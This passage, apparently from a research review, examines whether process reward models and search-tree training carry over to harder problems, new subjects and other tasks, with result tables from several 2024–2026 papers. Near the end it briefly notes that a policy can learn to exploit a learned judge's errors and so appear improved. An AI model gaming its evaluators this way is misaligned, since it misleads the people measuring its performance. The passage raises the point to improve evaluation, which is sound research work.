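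The lead on AMC23 also grew with the budget, from 15 points at about 3,000 tokens to 30 at the largest budget. Counting the verifier's computation would shrink this lead but not remove it. However, as in its main experiments, the paper didn't compare the method with best-of-N using the same verifier. The test problems also weren't very unfamiliar, since MATH already includes problems from the AMC contests and ASDiv's word problems resemble GSM8K's.

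The same paper has a similar result in programming. A verifier trained without any problems from the HumanEval benchmark improved an existing tree search by about 10 points there, roughly as much as on a benchmark it had trained on. In these experiments, the verifier ranked only the plans. The programs' own tests scored the code, so the search also relied on an outcome check.

Verifiers seem to differ greatly in how well they find errors in solutions to unfamiliar problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several on ProcessBench. All four verifiers in the table have 7 billion parameters. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain harder competition problems than the other two sets in ProcessBench.

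| Verifier (ProcessBench score) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues' PRM, without retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| The same method, with retrieval | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

The Skywork and Qwen PRMs scored almost the same on GSM8K, but the Skywork PRM scored less than half as much as the Qwen PRM on OlympiadBench. Testing both only on easy problems would not have revealed this gap. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports a similar contrast between smaller PRMs. On average, its PRM, trained only on MATH, scored slightly below a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, but it scored higher on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

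Zhu and colleagues try to help the verifier with unfamiliar problems by adding similar questions with known solutions to its prompt. Their system then searches those solutions for steps like the one under review. It finds similar questions first because similar steps can mean different things in different problems. For example, "p" may stand for a prime number or a probability.

They also point out that a step can be unfamiliar to a verifier even when the question is familiar. One model may tend to set up equations where another lists cases, so a verifier trained on one model's solutions can be less accurate at judging the other's.

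Retrieval raised the score on all four sets, but the largest gain, nine points, was on GSM8K. The average gap between the two easier sets and the two harder ones stayed at 13 to 14 points. Retrieving examples therefore seems to help the verifier in general, without specifically fixing its weakness on harder problems. The test used fixed solutions, so it doesn't show whether retrieval would make a search more accurate.

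### New subjects

The decline is clearest outside mathematics and the sciences that rely on it. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested maths PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each question, then chose an answer by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with an unweighted vote.

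| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Change with Math-Shepherd (points) | Change with Qwen's PRM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All subjects except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

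Each subject had at most 150 questions, so a change of 0.7 points is about one question. In biology, history and philosophy, the PRMs made almost no difference, but they were only weighting a vote, which limits the harm a bad score can do. When the maths PRMs picked a single solution instead, they did not beat the majority vote, even in chemistry, physics and the other subjects close to mathematics.

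Zeng and colleagues then trained a PRM on all 14 subjects. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled about 84,000 solutions by finding the first bad step in each. In law, the new PRM raised accuracy by 7.9% over a majority vote. Beam search and MCTS also performed better with it than with a PRM trained only on mathematics.

One possible explanation is that the PRM had simply adapted to the format of the questions. To check this, the team trained one version on the mathematics questions alone and another on a random sample of the same size from all the subjects. The mixed version did better, even in mathematics, so variety seems to have helped. But the training data included every test subject, so although the result shows that developers can train a verifier for law, it doesn't show that a verifier can judge law without having seen any.

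The method also depends on answer keys. The labelling model's prompt included the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. In a small manual check, people agreed with 83% of the model's "fully correct" verdicts. Without the answer and definitions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. It would therefore be hard to make the same kind of training data for an open-ended legal opinion, which has no answer key.

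*ContextPRM* (2025) comes closer to testing a new subject, because it trains a PRM on one subject and evaluates it on others. The PRM learns to judge whether each step follows coherently from the earlier ones, and the paper reports strong transfer. Coherence may plausibly carry over between subjects, but it doesn't guarantee correctness. In the bakery problem, for example, "10 − 9 = 1" follows coherently from "4 + 6 = 10".

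Some maths PRMs are still useful in other fields. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) finds that the scores of one such PRM correlate with correctness on GPQA's science questions and on StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' results, because a score can correlate with correctness and still add nothing to a vote that already picks the same answers. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), PRMs trained on mathematics also improved code generation on most tests.

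*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) had less consistent results. Its PRMs, trained with step labels only for mathematics, always beat outcome verifiers on MATH-500 when choosing among 64 solutions. Outside mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter PRM did better than the outcome verifier on programming and worse on GPQA, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the opposite. This suggests that step scores have no dependable advantage in fields without step labels.

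### Policies trained on search trees

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on search trees helps on unfamiliar problems. They kept SciQ, a set of science exam questions, out of preference training. The policy's accuracy on it still rose from 80.8% to 88.5%. Majority voting over more samples from the starting model levelled off at around 84%, so training raised accuracy more than extra sampling did.

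Most of the gain had little to do with tree search. Preference training on whole answers reached 87.6%, accounting for 6.8 points of the 7.7-point gain. Fine-tuning directly on the answers, without any reasoning, reached 86.4%. Training on tree-search pairs drawn only from the starting model reached 87.4%, slightly less than whole-answer preference training with fresh samples.

The tree's lead over whole-answer training was therefore 0.9 points, or nine questions in a validation set of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The lead was about as small on science tests whose training questions the policy had seen (1.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on a set of middle-school questions), so it didn't shrink on the unfamiliar test, but it had little room to. The lead was much larger on CommonsenseQA, but the team had no unseen test of common sense, so we don't know whether that larger lead would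 carry over.

SciQ was also only mildly unfamiliar, because the training data contained other science exams. STAIR got slightly better at a less familiar task, resisting disguised harmful requests, in the first round, before the team added any to the training data. rStar-Math's published scores on other maths tests can't show whether the gains hold on unfamiliar problems, because they too include search at answer time.

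### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Studies that don't use tree search show that training methods can differ in how well their gains transfer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics and tested them on 18 benchmarks. They trained one version of each model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and another to imitate about 40,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows some of the results.

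| Benchmark (score, %) | Qwen3-14B: start | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gemma-3-12B: start | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
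| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Success in mathematics was a poor predictor of success on other benchmarks. On the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning improved the Qwen model on eight and the Gemma model on four, although both were trained on the same problems. Imitation usually transferred worse, lowering the Gemma model's score on all 14 and the Qwen model's on ten. But it also gave the Qwen model its best results on AIME and GPQA, so reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer better.

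After imitation, both models scored 0.0% on two benchmarks where they had started between 36% and 61%. They had probably stopped giving their answers in the format the grader expected, or reached the length limit before answering, so some of the drop may not be due to forgetting.

Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the policy first picks a method and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours every method that works on the training problems and keeps the policy's original preferences among them. On a new problem, the chance of picking a method that works becomes

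P(favoured in training and works here) / P(favoured in training)

where both probabilities come from the original policy. Suppose a policy uses algebra half the time, lists cases 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time. In training, algebra and listing cases both work on all the related problems. If only listing cases works on the new problem, the chance of picking it rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If only a diagram works, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero. Imitating a teacher who always used algebra would remove listing cases as well.

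The formula describes an idealised limit, and real training is less extreme. After reinforcement learning, the average number of distinct methods in a set of Qwen's sampled solutions fell from 3.24 to 2.66 on 240 questions. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that hadn't appeared in 16 samples from the original model. With 1,024 samples per problem, coverage fell from 97.8% to 96.6% on MATH-500 but rose from 34% to 51% on a puzzle called BoxNet.

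This account suggests tree training should do less damage than the imitation results imply. AlphaMath, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math also rely on imitation, but mostly of traces the policy generated. Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's heavier losses to a poor match with its Qwen teacher, and a policy trained on its own traces has no such mismatch. They didn't test this with search trees.

Other studies only partly agree. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages other abilities less than imitation does, but it finds limited gains outside mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that transfer can be mostly one-way. Reinforcement learning in any of four fields improved MATH-500 scores, but performance on logic problems and puzzles hardly improved without training on those tasks.

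Training on puzzles can help with mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On a set of very hard olympiad problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is better evidence of general skill than a maths-trained model's gain on another maths test, though it doesn't show that the model could tell which of its answers were right.

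Improvements in answer formatting can be mistaken for transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models trained to find counterexamples improved on MATH-500 from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model scored so low largely because it didn't put its answers in the required form, which imitation taught it to do. The paper therefore credits the transfer to reinforcement learning, which added only 10 of the 52 points.

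### Separating the tree from the extra data

Test questions that were not used in fine-tuning may still be in a model's pretraining data. SciQ appeared in 2017, six years before Mistral-7B, the model that Xie and colleagues trained, so Mistral-7B could have been pretrained on its questions. If it was, any training that made the model more likely to reproduce memorised answers would look like transfer. Recent contests such as AIME reduce this risk, but they have few problems.

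Open-ended tasks are harder to evaluate, because often only a learned judge can grade the answers at scale. If the judge shares the training verifier's errors, a policy that has learned to exploit those errors will seem to have improved on the new task. Using a judge from another model family would reduce this risk, and people could check the judge by grading a random sample of the answers themselves. Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but they don't test whether a model can write, for example, a sound legal opinion.

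No experiment described here separates the tree's effect on unfamiliar problems from the effect of extra data sampled from the current policy. A good one would train four copies of the same policy on different data:

- whole-answer pairs from independent traces;
- step-wise pairs from independent traces, with rollouts to label the steps;
- whole-answer pairs from the finished solutions in search trees;
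- step-wise pairs from those same trees.

All four versions would use the same problems, answer key and total compute, including rollouts and scoring, and would draw new samples from the current policy in each round. Comparing the two kinds of pair from the same trees would isolate the value of step labels. Comparing step-wise pairs from trees with step-wise pairs from independent traces would isolate the value of the search. Each policy would then write one trace per test problem, without a verifier. The test problems would come from a harder level, a recent contest, a new subject and a new kind of task. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

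The tests would also have to be much larger than usual. If two policies score about 88% and answer separate sets of questions, each needs about 17,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. If they answer the same questions and exactly one policy is right on 6% of them, about 5,000 questions are enough.
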